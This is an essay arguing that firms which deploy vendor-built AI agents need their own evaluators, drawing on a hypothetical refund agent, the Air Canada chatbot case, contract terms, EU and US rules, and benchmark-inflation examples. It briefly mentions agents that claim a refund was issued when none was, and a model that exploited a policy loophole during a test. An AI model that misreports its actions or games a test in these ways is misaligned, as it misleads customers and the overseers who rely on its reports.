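# The Case for In-House Evaluation of AI Agents Built by Others

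## AI agents bought from others, and who checks them

An in-house evaluator is an employee or small team that tests an AI agent their firm uses but another company built. The evaluator did not sponsor the agent's purchase. Firms usually buy or rent their agents, so much of what they know about them comes from the seller. The argument for in-house evaluation is that this knowledge is not enough, and that a firm needs its own people to find out how the agent behaves with the firm's customers, staff and records.

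An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over several steps, using tools such as databases, email or payment systems. For example, a chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, while an agent can look up the order, compare it with the policy and send the refund.

A hypothetical retailer buys a refund agent from the vendor that built it. The agent will handle 40,000 refund requests a month and may approve refunds of up to $200 on its own. The vendor reports a 94% success rate. If that rate held for the retailer's customers, about 2,400 requests a month would fail, but the retailer can't tell from the figure what those failures would be. The agent might refuse a customer who was owed money, pay one who was not, issue the same refund twice, or tell a customer that a refund is on its way when no payment has gone out.

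### The agent system

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. A model cannot issue a refund on its own, so developers give it instructions, data and tools. They also add a layer of software, called the harness, that passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. The agent system is everything a firm deploys: the model, instructions, tools, permissions, data and the people who supervise it. At the retailer, it includes the clerk who decides refunds above $200.

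*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, compares the model to an engine and the system to the finished product around it. The same weakness takes a different form in each. A general-purpose model may make up a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot can make up a refund policy and an agent can process the wrong refund.

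An agent's permissions matter as much as its model. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) point out in *AI-GRACE* that the same language model can run in a read-only assistant or in an agent with authority to change a firm's records, so tests of the model alone cannot justify either use. The paper illustrates its proposed method with a fictional bank and reports no trial of it, but this point hardly needs one. If the retailer used the vendor's model only to draft replies for a clerk to send, the model's mistakes would take up some of the clerk's time, but if the model had access to the payment system, the same mistakes would cost money.

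The harness also affects the result. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) treats it as part of what a test measures, since a restrictive harness can hold a capable model back and a loose one can add noise. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, went further at a technology conference in October 2026. She said a weaker model with a better harness could easily outperform a leading one, according to *Evaluadores de IA embebidos*, a Spanish-language news report by Cadena 3. Her remark fits the engineers' experience that El Filali and Bedar collect, but it was not a measurement.

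A high rank on a public leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that an agent will work for a buyer. Singapore AISI warns that a model with strong scores may still fail once developers add a firm's own data or input and output filters, or when conversations run over many turns.

Testing a system also changes what counts as a right answer. In *What is AI agent evaluation?*, a page from IBM, which sells software for governing AI, Stryker and Shmueli-Scheuer note that some agents produce no text, so success means a correctly updated record or a sent message. When an agent does produce text, the text may depend on earlier actions, such as a database query, that need their own checks. For the refund agent, the sentence "your refund has been issued" is weak evidence. An evaluator checks the payment system for the right amount in the right account, then checks whether the agent consulted the right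 order along the way.

The vendor cannot ship the whole agent system, because it includes the retailer's data, permissions and clerks. The system is first complete when someone connects the agent at the retailer.

### Who can see and change what

Four parties usually have a hand in that system. A model laboratory trains the model. The vendor builds the agent, often on a model it rents from the laboratory. An integrator, which may be a consultancy, the vendor's own staff or the buyer's IT department, connects the agent to the buyer's systems. The deploying firm puts it to work. Contracts move the boundaries, but a typical division looks like this:

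| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model laboratory | How it trained the model, and its own tests of it | The model, including when to update or retire a version |
| Vendor | The agent's code and instructions, and the vendor's test results | Instructions, tools, default limits, and which model to rent |
| Integrator | The connections between the agent and the firm's systems | Which records the agent reads or writes, and when it must ask a person |
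| Deploying firm | Its own orders, customers, rules, complaints and losses | Spending limits, supervision, the range of cases, and whether to use the agent at all |

The gaps in this table matter because, as *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (March 2026) explains, each party can generally see and control only the components it manages, while changes in one component affect the others. If the laboratory updates the model, the refund agent may start to treat borderline claims differently even though nobody at the retailer has changed anything. The vendor may not be free to switch models in response. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes that software built around one model's peculiarities can be costly to move to another.

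*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that users, here the deploying firms, best understand how they will use a system and therefore what its failure would do to them, but may not know about limitations that others found further up the supply chain. (That paper uses "deployer" for the organisation that adapts a model for a use, which is closer to the vendor here. The EU's AI Act uses it for the organisation that uses the finished system.) *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that model providers, such as the laboratory, cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only from a particular combination of agent design, tools and surroundings.

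The retailer does not need to test everything. The same paper holds that some problems, such as an agent's capacity to reproduce sensitive training data, are best solved in the model itself. A retailer cannot retrain the model and would waste effort by duplicating the laboratory's work.

Integrators often write tests for the agents they set up. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) lists among their tasks choosing which systems an agent may read or alter, designing human approvals, and building tests and monitoring. An integrator who does all of this checks its own work. Limited access to records can also make evaluation harder. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a system built on another company's model as a stack of layers, from the underlying computers to the records of the system's conduct, with different parties holding rights in different layers. An evaluator wants the trajectory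 of each case, which is the full record of the agent's steps, including its tool calls. If the vendor keeps those records and the contract gives the retailer no right to them, the retailer can see which refunds went out but has to guess why the agent issued them.

### Evaluation, risk assessment, monitoring and audit

Evaluation here means running the agent system on chosen cases under known conditions and comparing what it does with a standard fixed beforehand. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that developers and regulators use evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to release, while adopters use them to judge whether it can take over particular tasks in their own organisation. Much of the literature focuses on the developer's purpose. Even El Filali and Bedar, who write about agents in ordinary business use, borrow a definition from Anthropic's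 safety policy in which evaluations give early warning that a model is nearing a dangerous capability. The retailer needs to know whether this agent, with these permissions, handles its refunds properly.

The choice of standard can decide the result. El Filali and Bedar describe a test in which Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had to book a flight and found a loophole in the airline's policy. It solved the customer's problem but failed the test as written. A refund agent that found similar loopholes would please shoppers at the retailer's expense, and a vendor that measures customer satisfaction might count those cases among its 94%.

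Before any test, a risk assessment sets out what could go wrong, how badly and how likely, and what the firm will not accept. The retailer might decide that a refund to a stranger's account is intolerable at any rate, while an unnecessary hand-over to a clerk is merely undesirable. El Filali and Bedar separate this work from evaluation, which shows whether the failures occur, how often and under which conditions. A firm that tests without a risk assessment can't tell which failures should stop the launch.

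Monitoring means observing the agent on live cases after it has gone into service. Its advantage is that the customers are real, and Singapore AISI calls it essential because an agent's behaviour may shift as the connected systems and the ways people use it change. But the evaluator no longer picks the cases, and often does not know the right answer until somebody complains, by which time a mistaken refund, for example, has already been paid. Evaluation before launch can deliberately test the agent on a rare and expensive case with no money at stake.

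An audit examines whether the evidence supports what a firm or vendor claims, and whether people followed their own procedures. An auditor may never run the agent. To check the 94%, an auditor would ask for the test cases, the pass mark and the scoring rules, and would check that nobody had quietly dropped failures. El Filali and Bedar want evaluators to keep these materials so that others can inspect them. Cuneo and colleagues add that the file should separate the agent's own account of an action from the authoritative record of what the system executed. People in AI also use "audit" loosely for almost any test by an outsider, which is one reason to ask what checks an "audited" agent has had.

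### Three meanings of "embedded evaluator"

In discussions of AI in late 2026, "embedded evaluators" usually means outside assessors who work inside an AI laboratory, not the people described above. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, uses the term for independent organisations placed in the companies that build the most advanced models, several of which had just pledged to admit them. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) write in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that such assessors should have access like an employee's, covering internal systems, staff and documents. But under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit's staff will spend six weeks on site with access that Transluce describes as less than that. These assessors study a laboratory's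 models and safety practices, so the retailer could learn nothing about its own refunds even if they did that work very well.

"In-house evaluation" could also describe the work of a tester on the team that builds an agent. This tester mostly wants to know whether a recent change broke something, so a sudden drop in the score matters more than its level. The work is valuable, and it is quick because the tester can talk directly to the engineer responsible. The tester also shares the team's deadline. A vendor will normally have such testers, and a retailer whose own engineers adapt the agent may have them too.

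The deploying firm's own checker is the subject here, under the name "in-house evaluator". This person works for the retailer, tests an agent that came from elsewhere, and belongs neither to the project team that installs it nor to the department that wanted it. (To add to the confusion, Item's *Embedded Evaluator*, an entry in a company glossary, applies the phrase to a piece of software that checks an AI system's output as it runs.)

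### The argument in six premises

The case for giving a deploying firm such a person runs as follows.

1. The deploying firm bears much of the harm when a bought agent fails.
2. The vendor's evidence about the agent is evidence chosen by a party with a stake in the sale.
3. Even honest vendor evidence may not hold in the deploying firm.
4. Tests in the firm's own conditions can supply what is missing.
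5. The people who run those tests must be independent of both seller and buyer, where "buyer" means the managers who sponsored the purchase.
6. The firm cannot buy some of this work from outside.

Therefore the firm needs in-house evaluators.

The first four premises, if true, establish only that somebody should test the retailer's refund agent. The demand for independence rules out the project team that bought it, but the retailer could still hire a testing company. Only the last premise, that some of the work cannot come from outside, makes a member of the retailer's own staff necessary, so the conclusion depends heavily on it.

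Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence. If a vendor tested scrupulously and published every failure, that would address the concern about its stake in the sale, but its 94% figure would still come from other customers' requests under other returns policies. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, says it is "very difficult" to get results that are informative outside the test setting.

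His remark supports the third premise but casts doubt on the fourth. A trial at the retailer is also a test setting, and customers in December may differ from those sampled in June. In the same report, Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, says that testing a whole system rather than just a model introduces more sources of variation. The retailer's own figure may therefore be more relevant than the vendor's but less exact. A rough figure can be enough to reject a bad agent but not to choose between two decent ones.

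*The Integrator Advantage* says a firm "cannot outsource the tacit knowledge" of how its invoices and customer exceptions really work. This is plausible, since shops have refund rules that nobody wrote down. But the paper uses the point to argue for hiring or training integrators, not independent testers, and refund clerks can share what they know with outsiders. Singapore AISI tells evaluators either to develop expertise in the relevant field or to have access to people who have it. An outside tester who spent a fortnight with two experienced clerks might learn most of what is needed. The sixth premise is therefore only that *some* of the work must stay inside, and the number of people a firm needs depends on how much.

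The argument also holds only if the harm that testing prevents is worth more than the salaries and time it takes, though this condition is unstated. At 40,000 requests a month, a small error repeats very often before anyone notices. A shop with forty requests a month could have its owner read every one instead.

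## Who answers when a bought agent does harm

If the refund agent pays a customer twice, the extra money leaves the retailer's account at once, whoever built the agent. The retailer bears that loss unless it can recover the money from the customer or the vendor. If the agent refuses a customer an $80 refund that the retailer owes, the customer bears the loss, and the retailer is $80 better off unless the customer complains, shops elsewhere or brings a claim. The first premise, that the deploying firm bears much of the harm when a bought agent fails, is therefore plainly true of overpayments, but whether it holds for harm to customers depends on the law and on how many customers pursue their claims.

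### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Lawyers often begin with a small Canadian case about an airline refund. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. A chatbot on the site replied that the airline offered reduced bereavement fares, which customers could claim after travelling if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its reply linked to a page on the site stating that the airline accepted no claims after travel. Moffatt booked two one-way flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a refund.

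Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on the site, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

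Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that a loss resulted. Rivers found all five. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 for the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fare, plus interest and fees.

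The ruling has limited reach. Business Law Today, an American legal magazine, notes that it is not a court decision. In a message to a mailing list for private-law scholars, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Rivers decided the case on the documents. The claimant had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so a firm that submitted clear terms as evidence might do better.

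No vendor appears in the case either. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about its chatbot, so it is unclear whether another company built it and, if so, whether that company should have reimbursed the airline. The central reasoning would still apply to a bought chatbot, because Rivers held the airline responsible for everything on its website. That is also why the result surprised few lawyers. Barry Sookman, a Canadian lawyer, describes it in his commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) as an incremental step from older cases about pre-programmed tools.

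Testing could matter to such a claim. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and he mentioned no testing in his reasons. A firm that had tested its chatbot and corrected the faults would have had some evidence of reasonable care. Testing would help the shop less if the refund agent refused a refund that the shop's own terms promised, because the customer could rely on the contract of sale and would not usually need to prove carelessness.

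Moffatt waited fifteen months for C$812. Few people would wait that long for an $80 refund, so the retailer's legal exposure is probably much smaller than the harm to its customers. This weakens the first premise as an appeal to self-interest, because a retailer that counts only its own losses will test thoroughly for double payments but very little for wrongful refusals.

### What the vendor's contract leaves with the buyer

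A retailer that has lost money or paid a customer's claim may try to recover the money from the vendor. How much it gets usually depends on their contract. In such a contract, a warranty is a promise about the product, such as that it works as its documentation describes. A disclaimer removes responsibility for certain failures. An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that others bring against the buyer, and a liability cap limits how much one side can owe the other.

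Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares contracts for AI with those for other online software, using data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts for fairness.

| Term in the contract | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Cap on the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warranty that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
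| Commitment to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

The caps in AI contracts are close to those in other software contracts. Warranties differ much more, and this bears directly on the vendor's 94%. If the vendor has not promised that the agent will work as its documentation describes, a worse rate at the retailer may not breach the contract. However, Mack gives no sample size, and the figures show how common a term is but not its financial effect. A large buyer may also negotiate better terms.

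Suppose the retailer pays its vendor $120,000 a year, and a faulty update makes the agent issue 5,000 refunds twice. At an average of $60 per refund, the retailer loses $300,000. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the vendor owes at most $120,000 and the retailer bears at least $180,000. The retailer recovers the $120,000 only if the vendor broke a promise and had not disclaimed this kind of failure. An indemnity would not normally help, because nobody has sued and the loss is the retailer's own.

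Law firms that advise on these contracts also say the terms favor vendors. Bennett Jones' *The Hidden Hazards of Vendor AI Terms and Conditions* warns that vendors typically disclaim responsibility if their product contributes to a data breach, a regulatory violation or a discriminatory result. A guide in the National Law Review suggests asking for an indemnity against inaccurate outputs but says to expect some vendors to refuse. The buyer can use the refusal to bargain for other protection, such as an obligation to detect inaccuracies or to put a person in the process. These firms sell contract advice, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but their account agrees with TermScout's figures.

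A generous indemnity may also be worth little if the vendor cannot pay. According to Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap*, insurers increasingly limited or excluded cover for AI losses in 2025 and 2026. If one faulty update harmed forty customers of a small, uninsured vendor with an uncapped indemnity, the vendor could go bankrupt before paying the retailer's claim.

### Should the vendor pay instead?

There is a good economic argument for moving more of this loss to the vendor. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi popularized the view that a loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. If the agent pays twice because it does not notice that the first payment went through, the vendor can fix the fault once for every customer. If a hundred retailers each hired someone to find the fault, they would duplicate the work, and none of them could fix the agent. A vendor also has less reason to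 look for a failure it does not pay for.

But the retailer sets the agent's permissions and decides what to use it for. It chose to let the agent pay up to $200 without a clerk. It could cut that limit to $50 in an afternoon, which would give the clerks more work, and it knows better than the vendor whether that trade-off is worthwhile. If the retailer's staff load last year's returns policy into the agent, the retailer can prevent the resulting errors most cheaply. The economic argument therefore makes each side responsible for some faults, and a vendor made to pay for all of them would probably raise its price or insist on lower limits.

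Mack reports that vendors also argue AI behaves too unpredictably for rigid warranties. This is a reason not to promise that no refund will fail, but a weaker reason not to promise a failure rate. She suggests warranties tied to specific measures of performance, with service credits or retraining if the product falls short.

The law may shift some of the loss from the buyer to the vendor. State of AI's *AI Vendor Contract Negotiation*, a guide for buyers, interprets Mobley v. Workday, an American case about hiring software, as showing that a vendor can face discrimination claims directly if its product performs functions that traditionally belong to an employer. The vendor might still defeat such a claim, though, and on the guide's interpretation the employer can face claims too.

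If vendors fully guaranteed their agents, the retailer would have much less reason to test before launch. It would still have to notice that refunds were going wrong and show that the agent, not the retailer's policy file, was at fault. Few contracts now seem to offer anything like a full guarantee, so the first premise holds for the firm's own money even if the objection is right about how the law should work.

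### Three separate duties

A firm that must answer for an agent's harm does not necessarily have to check the agent beforehand. In many countries a shop must compensate a customer for a faulty kettle, but nobody expects the shop to test kettles. Even a firm that must check the agent need not use its own staff. A building owner who must have a lift inspected, for example, normally hires an inspector.

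People discussing AI rules often treat these duties as the same. The case for in-house evaluators would be easy to make if a law imposed the last duty, checking with one's own staff, but most of the rules require much less.

### The EU AI Act

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the fields where a stand-alone system can count as high-risk, including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Shop refunds are not among them, but a retailer would come under these duties if it bought an agent to screen job applicants, for example.

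The EU AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The duties for systems built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that other duties remain in place, including transparency duties that generally apply from August 2026.

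Article 26 of the Act sets out the duties of firms that use a high-risk system. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the amended text, in which the "provider" is the company that puts the system on the market. A retailer with a recruitment agent would have to follow the vendor's instructions and assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the agent. It would also have to ensure that any input data under its control was relevant and representative, monitor the agent, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the retailer had reason to think that the agent presented a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it would have to stop using the agent and inform the vendor and the authorities.

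Article 26 does not require the retailer to run its own tests before launch. The monitoring duty comes closest, but the retailer may base its monitoring on the vendor's instructions. The people who oversee the agent are more like the clerk who approves large refunds than like an evaluator.

Article 27 also requires an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights. The requirement applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs. This is a risk assessment in the sense used earlier, which a firm can complete without running the agent. In similar cases, a firm may rely on an assessment the vendor has already carried out.

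Under Article 25, a firm becomes the provider, with much heavier duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the retailer began using its refund agent to decide who could buy on credit, it would have the provider's duties, including a formal assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. The original vendor would have to disclose known limitations and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its agent into a high-risk system. Article 25 gives no such right to test to a retailer that only uses a high-risk system as intended.

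### Rules for American banks

American bank regulators have dealt with bought models for much longer. The Federal Reserve issued its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) jointly with two other federal regulators in April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. It covers quantitative models, such as a formula that turns a borrower's history into a credit score. It keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to change the outcome.

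SR 26-2 treats the validation of vendor products as an important part of managing models, even where the vendor keeps its code and data secret. The bank should understand the product's design and performance and keep checking that it remains accurate and fit for its purpose. SR 26-2 allows validation "either by internal or outside parties". When a bank uses outsiders, sound practice is to oversee them and fit their work into its own risk management. A bank could therefore hire others to run the tests but would still need someone who can interpret the results.

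This guidance is the closest thing to a considered official position on validating bought models, and it gives only modest support to the case for in-house evaluation. It is not binding, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for ignoring it. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

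SR 26-2 does not cover agents either. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their existing risk management. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticized the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in its companion bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the regulators planned to ask for information on the subject.

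On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued something more specific, Bulletin 2026-54, "Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework". ("Super Intelligence" is the federal government's new name for AI in general and does not imply an unusually capable system.) The framework groups what examiners may look at under six headings, which the OCC calls pillars:

- Purpose: what the bank allows the agent to do
- Risk: what follows if the agent gets it wrong
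- Control: the safeguards against wrong or unauthorised actions
- Oversight: who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it
- Resilience: how the bank detects, contains and repairs failures
- Assurance: the evidence that the controls still work

An in-house evaluator's work would fall mostly under assurance. This heading covers testing, independent challenge, audit and vendor risk management, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026).

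According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), the framework also sorts uses of AI into four tiers. In Tier 4, the least risky, people control the system and it exposes no customer or financial data. In Tier 1, the most critical, the system has significant autonomy and may affect customers or finances. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors examiners may consider: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the impact on customers or finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and provenance, which includes whether the system comes from a third party.

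Suppose a bank bought the refund agent to handle disputed card charges. If the agent could pay customers on its own, it would sit near Tier 1. If it only drafted replies for clerks, it would rank lower, but perhaps not in Tier 4, because it would still read customers' records. Greenberg Traurig explain that the OCC attaches no fixed controls to a tier. The bank therefore could not look up how much testing the agent needs. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) quotes the OCC's view that uses with higher consequences "may warrant" stronger measures, including more independent validation. The law firm's own advice on contracts gives the example of a customer-service agent that may answer questions about accounts but may not issue refunds.

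The bulletin is addressed to examiners and creates no new requirements. Steptoe notes that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. But the bank remains accountable for an agent that someone else built or hosts, including one that runs on a model from another company. According to the National Law Review, examiners may also check whether the bank's contracts give it enough rights to test the agent and to stop it.

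Guidance of this kind can influence a bank without binding it. Under the OCC's rule on guidance, which CustomsMobile reproduces, examiners may not criticise a bank for failing to follow guidance but may cite it as an example of sound practice. A bank that expects an examiner to ask how it tested its agent has a practical reason to have an answer, though an outside tester can provide one.

### Rules for American federal agencies

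The closest thing to a duty to use one's own staff applies to the US government. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, even if the vendor withheld the code. Broadly, AI is "high-impact" if it is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies also had to get an internal review from someone who had not been directly involved in developing the system.

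That reviewer looks much like an in-house evaluator. But for a bought agent, the condition excludes few people, since the official who chose the product did not develop it either. The memorandum replaced one that was only about a year old and could itself be replaced just as quickly, so an agency should confirm that it still applies before relying on it.

| Source of the duty | Answer for harm | Check the agent | Use own staff to check | Status |
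|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Yes, for misleading a customer | Only as part of reasonable care | No | Small-claims ruling, February 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Leaves compensation to other law | Monitor in use; check input data under the firm's control | No, though the firm must assign competent overseers | High-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Leaves compensation to other law | Written assessment of effects on rights | No | Some users of high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 |
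| SR 26-2 | Leaves compensation to other law | Expected for bought quantitative models | No, inside or outside | April 2026; not enforceable; excludes agents |
| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | Bank stays accountable to its regulator | Examiners may ask for evidence | No | November 2026; for examiners |
| M-25-21 | Leaves compensation to other law | Yes, for high-impact AI | Yes, for the independent review | Issued April 2025 |

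The retailer must answer to its customers under ordinary contract and consumer law, but that law doesn't specifically require it to test its refund agent. The rules for banks, federal agencies and high-risk systems under European law don't apply to it. It has reason to test mainly because the agent could lose it money and wrong its customers.

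## What a vendor's own assessment shows and leaves out

The retailer could skip much of its own testing if the vendor's results were sufficient. The second premise, that the vendor chose the evidence and profits from the sale, is a reason to doubt that they are. But the vendor also knows its agent better than anyone else does, so the premise matters only if the vendor's choice of evidence would change a buyer's decision.

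### What the buyer receives

A vendor self-assessment is any test result, report or assurance about an agent that comes from the company selling it. A buyer may get several kinds.

| Evidence | What a buyer can learn from it | What the retailer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| System card (a developer's report on the abilities, risks and tests of a model or agent) | Which dangers the developer looked for and what it found | Whether the agent follows a returns policy |
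| Benchmark score (a result on a fixed set of tasks) | How the model compares with others on those tasks | Whether the tasks resemble refunds |
| Security certificate | Whether an auditor found suitable controls for protecting data | Whether the agent pays the right amount |
| Customer case study | That at least one customer was pleased | How many were not |
| The vendor's own success rate, such as 94% | How often the agent passed the vendor's cases | How the vendor picked the cases and what it counted as success |

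A system card can be thorough and still have little to do with refunds. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, OpenAI reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent, in which Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This would be encouraging for a retailer whose vendor rents Astra, since a refund agent should also stay within its limits. But coding is quite different from handling refunds, and the vendor will have added its own instructions and tools.

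Certificates are easier to misread. SOC 2, a common one, is an auditor's report on, among other things, how a company protects its customers' data. A vendor could pass with no faults and still sell an agent that refunds the wrong orders.

### What agent developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the best count of these disclosures. It records what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by the end of 2025. Eight entries per agent cover safety, evaluation and social impact, 240 in all, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of them.

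The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 agents. Only four agents had their own system card, rather than one for the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Certificates were much more common, and only five agents had no documented compliance standard.

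The refund agent most resembles the index's 13 enterprise agents, which had the largest gaps. Of their safety entries, 66% were empty, compared with 44% for chat products. One of them, HubSpot's Breeze, had several compliance certificates and had gone through penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break in, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. The platform also largely leaves safeguards specific to each agent to the customer, who cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

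An empty entry does not prove that nobody ran a test, because Staufer and colleagues used only public information and did no testing of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies replied with substantive comments. A vendor may show a serious customer more under a confidentiality agreement. The index also excludes agents built for a single field, such as a product that only handles refunds. Still, the gaps extend beyond obscure or simple products. Of 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*.

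The companies that train models don't supply the missing information either. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that their average score on another index, which rates how much they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

Most developers publish little about safety, so a vendor's failure to publish results is only weak evidence against it. A retailer that rejected every vendor without published safety results would have almost no vendors left to buy from. It would learn more by asking vendors for their results privately and seeing which ones refused.

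### How honest scores come out too high

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple way to think about the scores that vendors do publish:

score = true quality + bias + noise ÷ validity

Noise is the effect of luck on the score, such as when a batch of cases is unusually easy. Validity is how well the test's cases still separate good systems from bad ones. As models master the easier cases, validity falls and noise has more effect. Bias is a predictable gap between the score and the truth. Adding good new cases reduces the effect of noise but does not reduce bias.

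One source of bias is contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. A vendor can get much the same effect without any leak if its engineers adjust the refund agent's instructions until it passes a particular set of 200 cases. The final score on those cases will overstate the agent's ability.

The choice of benchmark can also mislead, even when every score is right. OpenAI's launch post for Astra prominently featured ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on which the model did extremely well. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of models, found more mixed results. Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, the same as the model it replaced. It made up fewer facts than that model but did worse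 on banking support, which is much closer to handling refunds than puzzle games are. Companies understandably lead with their best results, but a retailer that read only the launch post would miss the decline in banking support, the result most relevant to its own use.

A buyer may not know who paid for a test. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems on which other models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) later reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had apparently told its creator, Epoch AI, not to disclose this until launch day. Buyers might have wanted to know about the funding, though the secrecy doesn't show that the score was wrong.

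### One model, two scores

The harness can greatly affect a score. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, ran Astra through the benchmark with two harnesses and published both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chose to write between moves. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long.

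The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" and 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort, and the second run cost more.

OpenAI had already argued that the standard harness was unfair to its models. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They point out that OpenAI's products use these settings.

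This is a good argument, because any developer can turn those settings on, and a buyer who will use them should care about the result with them on. ARC Prize accepts that the standard harness suits comparisons between models from different companies, while the adapter suits seeing what a model can do with its provider's own features. It now reports both.

TNW found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though the scores came from different harnesses. Sol's came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but a buyer who saw only the first comparison would think the new model was nearly perfect.

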